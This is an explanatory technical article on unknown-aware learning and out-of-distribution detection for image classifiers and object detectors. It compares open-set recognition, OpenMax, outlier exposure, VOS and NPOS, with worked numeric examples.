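# Unknown-aware learning: handling unknown inputs without labelled outliers

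## What is unknown-aware learning, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Unknown-aware learning trains a machine learning model to perform its task on familiar inputs and to flag unfamiliar ones, without using labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and classify each one. The approach is part of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the study of how to recognise inputs that differ from the training data.

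### The closed-world assumption

Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation, adjusting its parameters to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, on a set of labelled examples. A low training loss indicates good performance in use only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, which is called the closed-world assumption. Deployed systems receive inputs that violate this assumption, and an ordinary classifier has no way to label them as unknown. It assigns probabilities that sum to one across the K training classes and picks the most probable class, even when the input belongs to none of them.

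Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, opens with an object detector for driving scenes. Its training data came from BDD-100k, a collection of road footage. Given a photograph of a helicopter, the detector labels the helicopter as one of its known classes, with high confidence. The photograph comes from MS-COCO, a general image collection, so this is a demonstration and not an incident from the road. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, give a similar case in which a deer comes out as a pedestrian. (An object detector can also treat a region as background. That lets it pass over an unknown object, but not report one.)

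The high confidence is a separate fault from the forced choice. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received a probability of 91% on average. They put this down to the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. Write fₖ(x) for the raw output, or logit, of class k on input x. Then

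pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Because the exponential grows fast, a modest difference in logits becomes a large difference in probability. For example, a logit five points above another gives a probability about 148 times as large.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to distance, and the probability of one class tends to 1. The proof requires a mild condition on the weights and an unbounded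 input space. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They concluded that reprocessing the softmax output could not fix the problem, and changed the training instead.

In *VOS* (short for virtual outlier synthesis), Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) also attribute overconfidence on unknown inputs to how classifiers are trained. They trained a three-way classifier on three clusters of points in a plane, and its confidence stayed high far from all three. The loss is computed only on the training points, so it doesn't penalise certainty anywhere else.

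### Which inputs count as unknown

Known data, or in-distribution (ID) data, come from the training distribution and classes. Unknown data, or out-of-distribution (OOD) data, come from outside that distribution. In most of this literature, an unknown is more narrowly an input whose true class is not one of the training classes.

The narrower sense depends on the distinction between semantic shift, which introduces new classes, and covariate shift, which changes how known classes look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of covariate shift in a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used on night scenes. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as known, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues,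 2021) mentions one exception, medical imaging, where the operator may want the model to refuse any input that departs from its training distribution, whatever its class.

Unknowns also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives the example of a wolf as a near unknown for a dog classifier. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, separates near from far unknowns by the type of shift. Its near sets show only semantic shift, while its far sets also show an obvious covariate shift. When the known data are CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the near sets are two other collections of small photographs, and the far sets include surface textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. A detector could score well on the far sets by reacting to style alone.

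The difference between near and far unknowns matters when reading published results. Many image classification methods do well on far unknowns but struggle with near ones, as *BootOOD* (2025) notes, and most test sets in the earlier literature were of the far kind, according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) calls near unknowns more relevant for safety-critical systems. In object detection, however, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that near unknowns are easier to find than far ones. Detectors localised about 5% of the unknown objects in the far sets, while some methods localised about 20% in the near sets. Detectors only score objects they have put a box around, and the near objects that did get a box were easier to confuse with known ones.

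### From a score to an error rate

A detector of unknowns computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. By the usual convention, inputs that score at or above the threshold count as known and the rest as unknown. Developers set the threshold without any examples of unknowns, typically at the value that accepts 95% of the known data.

The commonest measure of quality is FPR95, the share of unknown inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as known at that threshold. Lower is better. The letters stand for "false positive rate", and they mislead newcomers, because "positive" here means known. Take these invented scores:

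| Inputs | Detection scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| 20 known | 9.8, 9.5, 9.1, 8.9, 8.8, 8.4, 8.2, 8.0, 7.7, 7.5, 7.3, 7.0, 6.8, 6.6, 6.1, 5.9, 5.5, 5.2, 4.6, 2.9 |
| 10 unknown | 7.1, 5.7, 4.9, 4.1, 3.8, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.5, 0.9 |

To accept 95% of the known inputs, the detector must accept 19 of the 20, which puts the threshold at 4.6. Three of the 10 unknown inputs (7.1, 5.7 and 4.9) score above it, so FPR95 is 30%. The known input that scores 2.9 falls below the threshold and sets off a false alarm. FPR95 does not measure false alarms, because the choice of threshold fixes their rate at 5%. That rate holds in use only while the known inputs resemble those used to set the threshold.

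AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random known input gets a higher score than a random unknown one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The table contains 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one known and one unknown input. The known input has the higher score in 182 of them, so the AUROC is 91%.

An AUROC of 91% sounds much better than an FPR95 of 30%, though both are calculated from the same thirty numbers. The gap can be wider in real results. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, against six sets of unknowns. With the simplest score, the average AUROC was 90.9%, but the average FPR95 was 51.0%, meaning the detector let through about half of the unknowns.

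Neither measure depends on how common unknowns are. Suppose the invented detector runs on 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are unknown. It flags seven of the unknown inputs and about 500 of the 9,990 known ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs are unknown. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted this weakness in AUROC and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does change with the proportion of unknowns.

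### Softmax and energy scores

The simplest detection score is the maximum softmax probability, maxₖ pₖ(x), which is the probability of the class the model predicts. It can work even when the probabilities themselves are misleading, because a detector needs only the order of the scores to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their CIFAR-10 classifier gave pictures of unfamiliar scenes an average top probability of 72%, yet the same probabilities separated those pictures from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 95%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", still described the score as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

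Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in its place. In its basic form,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Known inputs tend to have low energy, so the detection score is −E(x). The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) plus the largest logit, and adding that logit removes information about the overall level of the logits. For example, an input with the logits 10, 2 and 1 and another with the logits 5, −3 and −4 both get a top probability of 0.9995, because the gaps between their logits are the same. Their negative energies, however, are about 10 and 5. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

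In the CIFAR-10 test, switching to the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% without retraining the classifier. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

They also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy marks an improbable input. This is not guaranteed. Adding the same amount to every logit of an input shifts its energy by that amount but leaves its probabilities, and therefore the ordinary training loss, unchanged. Ordinary training thus does not determine the level of the energy, and Du and colleagues, who build VOS on this score, write of proportionality to the log density "with some unknown factor". Training that acts on the energy directly can help control its level, provided it has examples of both known and unknown inputs.

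### Accuracy risk plus reliability risk

Du puts the aim of the whole programme into one expression. Training should minimise

R_accuracy + α · R_reliability.

The accuracy risk is the usual error on known data. The reliability risk measures how badly the model separates known inputs from unknown ones, and α sets its weight. When α is zero, the objective reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

Losses that add a weighted second term to the classification loss were in use before the name "unknown-aware learning". Hein and colleagues added a penalty for high confidence on noise images. Liu and colleagues added a term that pushes the energy of known images below one margin and the energy of a separate collection of outlier images above another. In VOS, the second term is the loss of a small binary classifier that takes the energy as input, and its weight is called β.

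The reliability risk is the difficult term, because a model can minimize it on known data alone by accepting every input as known. Training therefore needs examples of the unknown as well. Du writes that this term calls for large-scale human annotation, with each input labelled "known" or "unknown". The labels would be expensive, and no collection could be complete, because for a detector of cars and pedestrians, almost everything else in the world would count as unknown.

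Researchers have found three substitutes for labelled outliers. They can curate a set of real outlier images, a practice called outlier exposure. They can synthesise virtual outliers from the known data. Or they can use wild data, which consists of unlabelled inputs from deployment that mix known and unknown in an unmeasured proportion.

### What "minimal human labelling" means

Du describes his goal as reliable machine learning "with minimal human supervision". People no longer have to label inputs as unknown, but they must still label the known data by class and, for an object detector, draw boxes around the objects.

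A curated outlier set is a borderline case of labelled outliers. Its images don't need individual labels, but someone has to choose the collection and remove known classes from it. Liu and colleagues, for example, removed every CIFAR image from a large set of pictures scraped from the web. Evaluation also takes human work. To test VOS, Du and colleagues checked the unknown images by hand to make sure that none contained a known class. A deployed system may need further labels too.

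### Where the name comes from

The phrase appears in VOS (February 2022), which presents an "unknown-aware learning framework" with an "unknown-aware training objective". A month later, Du and colleagues applied it to object detectors that learn from unlabelled objects in video. Du's 2025 thesis uses the phrase in its title and extends it to wild data. Usage still varies somewhat. The abstract of Du's talk at the AI conference AAAI-26, *Teach AI What It Doesn't Know* (2026), applies the name only to outlier synthesis and lists wild data under another heading. The broader sense is more useful because both techniques supply the examples of unknowns that the training objective needs and the labelled data lacks.

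The name is used mainly by one research group. Xuefeng Du is the first author of both 2022 papers, and Yixuan Li, who supervised his thesis, is the last author of both. She is also an author of the energy paper and of the survey by Yang and colleagues. The group also uses the word "paradigm". In his thesis, Du looks forward to unknown-aware learning as "a standard paradigm", and in *Research Statement* he describes an "automated outlier generation paradigm". The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the techniques a more modest place, classifying outlier exposure, the generation of artificial outliers and training on wild data as branches of OOD detection, alongside scores like energy that leave the trained classifier unchanged.

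## How does it differ from open-set recognition?

Open-set recognition is an older line of research with nearly the same aim. A system must assign inputs from the known classes to the right class and reject inputs from any other class as unknown. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem. They distinguished classification, where all the classes are known, from recognition, where inputs also come from many unknown classes.

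### Open space risk and openness

Scheirer and colleagues worked with support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. A linear one for the class "dog" divides inputs with a plane and labels everything on one side "dog", however far an input is from any training picture of a dog. In their illustration, a raccoon falls on the dog side because the only non-dogs in the training data were birds and frogs.

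They call the region far from known data open space. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that takes in both the open space and the training examples of the class. Open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

which is the fraction of the territory labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. For a linear classifier this fraction is close to 1. Suppose the training data fill a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the outer ball has radius 2, and the plane passes through the centre. The inner ball has 1/2¹⁰ of the volume of the outer one, so the open space risk is about 99.9%. Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and labels only the slab between the two. The slab's share of the ball shrinks towards zero as the ball grows.

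Open-set recognition, as they define it, means minimising R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f), where R_O is the open space risk, R_E is the error on the labelled training data and λ is a weight. Du's objective also has two parts, an accuracy risk and a weighted reliability risk. Open space risk depends only on where the known data lie, so it can be defined without examples of unknowns, but reliability risk needs something to stand in for them.

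Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how incomplete the training classes are:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. A standard benchmark trains on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and tests on all 200. The benchmark's openness is 1 − √(40/220), or 57%. Openness is zero when the training, testing and target classes are the same.

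Openness is calculated from the number of classes, not their similarity, which turns out to matter more. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested classifiers of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes on other ImageNet categories. Increasing the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Keeping 1,000 unknown classes but choosing ones closer in meaning to the known classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points.

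### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) brought these ideas to deep networks with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax function in an already trained network.

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly. For each class, average their activation vectors, which hold the scores for all classes just before the softmax.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. (Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small values, motivates the choice of distribution.) The fitted curve converts any distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
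3. For a new input, take the ten classes with the highest scores. Multiply the score of the class at rank i by 1 − ((10 − i)/10) · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the outlier probability for that class. The top class can lose up to 90% of its score, and the tenth loses nothing.
4. Add up everything removed in this way and make it the score of an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply the softmax function to the enlarged list. Reject the input if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

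(The formula printed in the paper has the Weibull term in step 3 the wrong way round. Its text describes the version above, as does *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017).)

The method relies on related classes responding together. A picture of a hammerhead shark usually raises the score for great white sharks too. Take an invented network with three classes, in which the average hammerhead picture scores 10 for hammerhead, 7 for great white and 1 for baseball. A new input scores 10, 1 and 4. Softmax gives "hammerhead" a probability of 99.7%, although the pattern is wrong for a shark. Suppose that the outlier probability is 0.9 for hammerhead and 1 for the other two classes, and that OpenMax revises the top three classes instead of ten:

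| Class | Score | Weight | Revised score | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 3.4% |
| Baseball | 4 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| Great white | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Unknown | | | 7.3 | 95.5% |

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 came from the known ImageNet classes and 15,000 from 360 categories that ImageNet had dropped. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, synthetic pictures that people can't recognize but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4%.

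Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on OpenMax's "unknown" probability limits open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors, but the proof does not establish that unknown inputs will land in open space. They expect OpenMax to accept most unknowns that are fine-grained variants of a known class, such as another species of shark. They also suggest tuning its settings on training images plus a sample of open-set images, which would require some examples of unknowns.

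### Differences of substance and of convention

| | Open-set recognition | Unknown-aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify the known classes and reject the rest | The same |
| Output | A known class or "unknown" | A known class and a detection score, which a threshold turns into the same answer |
| Training data | Labelled known data, sometimes with generated unknowns | Labelled known data plus virtual outliers or wild data |
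| Assumption about unknowns | They lie far from the known data | They resemble the virtual outliers, or they occur in the wild data |
| Usual test | Classes held out of one dataset | Images from a separate dataset |

Classifying known inputs doesn't distinguish open-set recognition from unknown-aware learning. Researchers often describe open-set recognition as OOD detection plus this classification, but unknown-aware learning also includes accuracy on known data in its objective. Open-set recognition and OOD detection also share scores. *Open Horizons* (2025) applies softmax, energy and two distance-based scores, all standard in OOD detection, to an open-set task with six known CIFAR-10 classes. Du lists OpenMax among the OOD detection scores.

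The benchmarks differ more visibly. One of the open-set tests collected in *OpenOOD* treats six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown, and another splits the CIFAR-100 classes in half. Known and unknown images come from the same collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in style. An OOD benchmark usually treats a whole dataset as known and draws its unknowns from other datasets, which may look quite different.

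Both fields break this convention, however. Scheirer and colleagues ran experiments across two datasets in 2013. A later open-set benchmark, CIFAR+10, trains on four CIFAR-10 classes and takes its ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives CIFAR-100 as an example of near unknowns in OOD testing, where CIFAR-10 is often the known data. Du's thesis includes a near-unknown test in which only the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 are known, much like the split in half.

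Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, suggest that open-set recognition should cover semantic shift and OOD detection should cover covariate shift. Unknown-aware learning would then mostly count as open-set recognition, because its unknowns are new classes.

The remaining difference is in the training data. The controlled setting that Vaze and colleagues use for open-set recognition rules out extra data, both for training and for choosing between models. Wild data would break that rule, but virtual outliers would not because they are made from the known data. Some open-set methods had also trained on generated unknowns years before VOS.

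### How far a good classifier gets

If a well-trained classifier already detects unknowns, special training to detect them adds less. Vaze and colleagues tested this by comparing a classifier's accuracy on its known classes with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They trained three kinds of model on the standard open-set benchmarks. The first was a plain classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability. The second used ARPL, which learns a point for each class to represent everything outside that class. The third added "confusing samples" to ARPL, which are generated stand-ins for unknowns, similar to virtual outliers.

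Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Pooling several datasets probably inflated this figure, because handwritten digits are easy on both measures and TinyImageNet is hard on both. Across a range of network designs with ImageNet as the known data, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

Changing the training on a single dataset gives more persuasive evidence. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues improved a plain classifier with longer training, stronger image augmentation and other standard techniques, none of which involve unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the plain classifier, from models trained for only 30 passes through the data, so some of the field's apparent progress had come from comparison with an undertrained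 baseline.

Vaze and colleagues also changed the detection score to the maximum logit. Training lengthens the network's internal feature vectors more for known images than for unknown ones, and longer vectors produce larger logits. Softmax cancels much of this difference, just as it cancels the overall logit level that the energy score preserves. With both changes, the plain classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave ARPL with confusing samples the same improved training, its average AUROC differed from the plain classifier's by 0.03 points.

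In unknown-aware learning, a gain from virtual outliers means little unless the plain classifier used for comparison was trained equally well. The plain classifier may still not be good enough, since its AUROC on the harder ImageNet test was only 72.8%.

The correlation also needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it. Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches its accuracy, so its low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. But calibration describes confidence on known inputs. Boult et al. had already warned in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that "uncertain is not unknown", since a model can be confident on an unknown input.

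Later studies found limits to this correlation. Wang and colleagues report that it turns negative on large datasets. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested four methods that keep updating a model while it is in use, on corrupted images mixed with unknown classes. They found that current methods struggle to combine accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones. The methods also updated the models on some unknown inputs.

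### Methods from both fields on the same tests

Wang and colleagues trained one type of network in three ways: as a plain classifier, with ARPL and confusing samples, and with outlier exposure. They then applied scores from both fields to six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and to four open-set tasks. These are the average AUROCs with the maximum logit as the score:

| Training | OOD detection tests | Open-set tests |
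|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| ARPL with confusing samples | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.6% | 93.6% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, and across their experiments Wang and colleagues found that methods good at one task tended to be good at the other. That supports treating the two as one problem. The table also shows a benefit from training against unknowns, but not in every case. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the open-set tasks, outlier exposure scored 80.2%, below the plain classifier's 81.3%.

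The advantage did not carry over to larger images and more classes. Wang and colleagues tried two sources of outliers in this setting, Places (photographs of scenes) and YFCC15M (a large general image collection). On the harder ImageNet test, the plain classifier reached 75.1%, compared with 75.6% with outliers from Places and 72.6% with outliers from YFCC15M. On the harder test with unknown bird species, the plain classifier reached 79.3%, compared with 73.8% with Places and 70.3% with YFCC15M.

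They attribute the difference between the small-scale and large-scale results to how closely the training outliers resemble the test unknowns. In the small-scale tests, the nearest neighbours of the unknown images tended to be in the outlier set. In the large-scale tests they often were not, and detection got worse as the distance between outliers and unknowns increased. The good results on small images may therefore be due in large part to a lucky choice of outliers.

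Newer detection scores are not clearly better on held-out classes either. *TriScore* (2026) introduces a score for OOD detection and also tests it on four open-set splits. Its average AUROC is 83.5%, compared with 84.9% for a nearest-neighbour score and 83.4% for the maximum softmax probability, the baseline from 2016. *TriScore* describes the open-set results as "not the strongest reason to adopt the method". These results compare only scores, so they don't show whether a different kind of training would have done better.

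### A new approach or an old problem?

There is a strong case that the goal of unknown-aware learning restates that of open-set recognition. In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues wrote an objective with one term for known data and another for the unknown, and open-set researchers later generated artificial unknowns for training. ARPL and a well-trained plain classifier perform almost equally well, which is a reason to doubt that such artificial examples contribute much.

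Open space risk is hard to turn into a training signal for a deep network because it requires choosing a space and a distance. Scheirer and colleagues note that computing it may be intractable even for simpler classifiers. OpenMax avoids this problem by leaving the network unchanged and correcting its scores afterwards. Training on real or synthetic examples of unknowns can also change the network's features, and the small-scale results for outlier exposure suggest that this can help a classifier that is already accurate.

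Those results also suggest that wild data is the more distinctive part of the programme. Virtual outliers may not resemble the unknowns that a system will meet, whereas wild data can contain those unknowns, which standard open-set recognition has no access to before testing.

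## How can a model be trained against unknowns that it has never seen?

The most direct way to get examples of unknowns is to collect real images of things outside the classes the model is learning. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of such images. The unknowns in their tests came from other collections, so the classifiers had to generalise from one kind of unknown to another. Later methods keep this scheme but construct the outliers automatically.

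### Outlier exposure

For a classifier with K classes, outlier exposure minimises

L = average over known (x, y) of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers x′ of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)].

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, for an outlier. With ten classes, this uniform prediction has a loss of 2.30, while a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and fine-tuned classifiers they had already trained.

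Their outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. (Their FPR95 figures can't be compared with those in most later papers. They treat unknowns as the positive class, so their FPR95 measures false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of unknowns.)

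The outliers did not have to look like the test unknowns. A classifier of house numbers got better at rejecting emojis when trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. The variety of the outliers mattered more. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of CIFAR-100 outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised AUPR from 78.5% to 85.1%, but using 50 classes raised it only to 85.3%. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection.

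Curating outliers takes work, and it is harder for object detectors because a single street scene contains known and unknown objects side by side.

### Generated images before VOS

In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), Neal and colleagues used a generative model to make images that resemble training examples but belong to no known class, and trained the classifier to put them in an extra class. Lee and colleagues (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the GAN to make images near the classifier's decision boundary, and trained the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them.

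Hendrycks and colleagues compared the GAN method with training on real outliers. For CIFAR-10, AUROC was 88.1% for the plain classifier, 89.6% with GAN images and 97.2% after further training on real outliers. They also tried adding noise to known images, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unknowns.

### How VOS makes an outlier

VOS avoids generating images altogether. It works with features, the numbers that a network computes in its last hidden layer. There are far fewer of them than there are pixels, which makes their distribution easier to model. Du and colleagues assume that the features of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that all classes share the same covariance matrix. The Gaussians may have different centres, but they have the same shape. Training then repeats these steps:

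1. Compute the features of a batch of known examples and add them to a store of 1,000 recent feature vectors per class.
2. From the stored features, calculate the mean μₖ of each class and the shared covariance matrix Σ.
3. Draw 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density. This is the virtual outlier v.
4. Pass v through the network's last layer to get its logits, and compute its energy E(v) from them.
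5. Update the network using the ordinary loss plus β times an uncertainty loss.

The density in step 3 depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (v − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μₖ),

which measures distance from the class mean relative to how much the features vary in each direction. In m dimensions, the density is exp(−d²/2) / ((2π)^(m/2) |Σ|^(1/2)).

The uncertainty loss trains a small binary classifier on the energy. Let φ be a two-layer neural network that takes the energy as its input, and define

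s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(x)))).

This is the estimated probability that x is known. The loss is

L_uncertainty = average over known x of [−log s(x)] + average over virtual outliers v of [−log(1 − s(v))].

In use, s(x) is the detection score. If φ outputs −4 for an input, the score is 0.98, and if it outputs 1, the score is 0.27. Developers set the threshold in the usual way. (The paper also prints a simpler zero-one version of the loss, with its signs reversed. The formula above matches the text.)

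For an object detector, the ordinary loss also covers box positions, and each class has a learned weight in the energy because some classes are much more common than others. Du and colleagues call their uncertainty loss "hyperparameter-free" because it does not need the two energy margins that Liu and colleagues had to tune. The full method still has settings to choose, including β and the size of the store.

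### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a network has only two features and two classes, A and B. Class A has its mean at (4, 0), and class B at (0, 4). The shared covariance matrix has 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Here are three of the 10,000 points drawn from class A's Gaussian:

| Point | Ordinary distance from mean | d² | Density |
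|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.259 |
| (2.0, 0.3) | 2.02 | 4.36 | 0.036 |
| (4.6, −2.1) | 2.18 | 18.0 | 0.00004 |

The last two points are almost equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the density at (4.6, −2.1) is about 900 times lower because the second feature normally varies little. In two dimensions, a draw has d² above 18 with probability exp(−9), or about 1 in 8,100. The least likely of 10,000 draws will typically be about this far out, so (4.6, −2.1) is a plausible virtual outlier.

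Let the logits of A and B be twice the first feature and twice the second. The mean of class A has logits of 8 and 0, giving a negative energy of 8.0. The outlier has logits of 9.2 and −4.2, giving a negative energy of 9.2, so an ordinary energy detector would rate it as more typical of the known data than the class mean. If φ(E) equals E at the start of training, the uncertainty loss is 0.0003 for a known input at the mean and 9.2 for the outlier, so this loss changes the model almost entirely in response to the outlier.

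The last layer cannot remove this error in every direction by itself. Negative energy is a convex function of the features, so it cannot peak at a class mean and decrease in every direction from there. VOS can work around this in two ways. The function φ can learn to give low scores to energies both above and below the usual range, and the earlier layers can move the features of known inputs.

Virtual outliers also look farther out in two-dimensional pictures than they are in spaces with many features. In this example, the outlier has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.2, compared with about 1.2 for a typical known point. With 1,000 Gaussian features, a typical known point has a distance of about 32 and the rarest of 10,000 samples has a distance of about 34, so the virtual outliers are only about 8% farther from the mean than typical known points.

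### Results on object detectors

Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 everyday classes such as cats and chairs, and on BDD-100k, which has ten road classes. The unknown objects came from MS-COCO and OpenImages, another general image collection. These are the FPR95 results for detectors with the same base network:

| Method | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD known, COCO unknown | BDD known, OpenImages unknown |
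|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 71.0% | 73.1% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| GAN outliers | 60.9% | 60.0% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| CSI (self-supervised training) | 59.9% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 35.5% |

VOS did best in all four tests, and its accuracy on known objects was about the same as the plain detector's. It beat the next best method by 9.4 points in the first test but by only 1.5 points in the last, where its own results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three training runs. Even in the first test, it accepted as known nearly half of the unknown objects it had put a box around.

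To find out whether the choice of outliers mattered, Du and colleagues trained PASCAL-VOC detectors with other kinds and tested them on COCO:

| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Pairs of known objects blended together, better of two settings | 64.0% |
| Known features with noise added | 68.0% |
| Regions that the detector considers background | 77.3% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
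| Pure Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |

Training with poorly chosen outliers is worse than training with none. Du and colleagues attribute the bad result for background regions to how close those regions are to the known data. Surprisingly, pure noise, which takes no account of where the known classes end, provides 2.3 of the 5.0 points that VOS gains over the energy score, so careful placement of the outliers accounts for at most the other 2.7. Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the energy undetermined, and any outliers that the network can separate from known data may help to set it.

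Performance also depends on how the network uses the outliers. When Du and colleagues assigned the same virtual outliers to an extra class, as open-set methods often do, FPR95 on COCO rose from 47.5% to 65.3%.

A PASCAL-VOC detector trained by outlier exposure, with real outliers from OpenImages, reached an AUROC of 90.2% on COCO, compared with 88.7% for VOS. The gap is small given that VOS needs no outside images, though the two detectors also used different losses. In image classification, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score, but its accuracy was about 0.2 points lower.

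### NPOS: nearest neighbours in place of Gaussians

Real features may not form Gaussian clusters. Suppose the class "car" contains front views and side views. They form two groups along one feature, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. Its density is highest at 0, where there are no cars, so virtual outliers will almost never appear there. The rarest of 10,000 draws will be near −12 or 12, far beyond the data.

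*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) removed the Gaussian assumption. The method finds the known examples whose k-th nearest neighbour is farthest away and treats them as the boundary of the data. It makes several copies of each, adds random noise to them and keeps the copy farthest from the known examples. In the example above, it could find the outer edges of both groups and possibly the inner edges.

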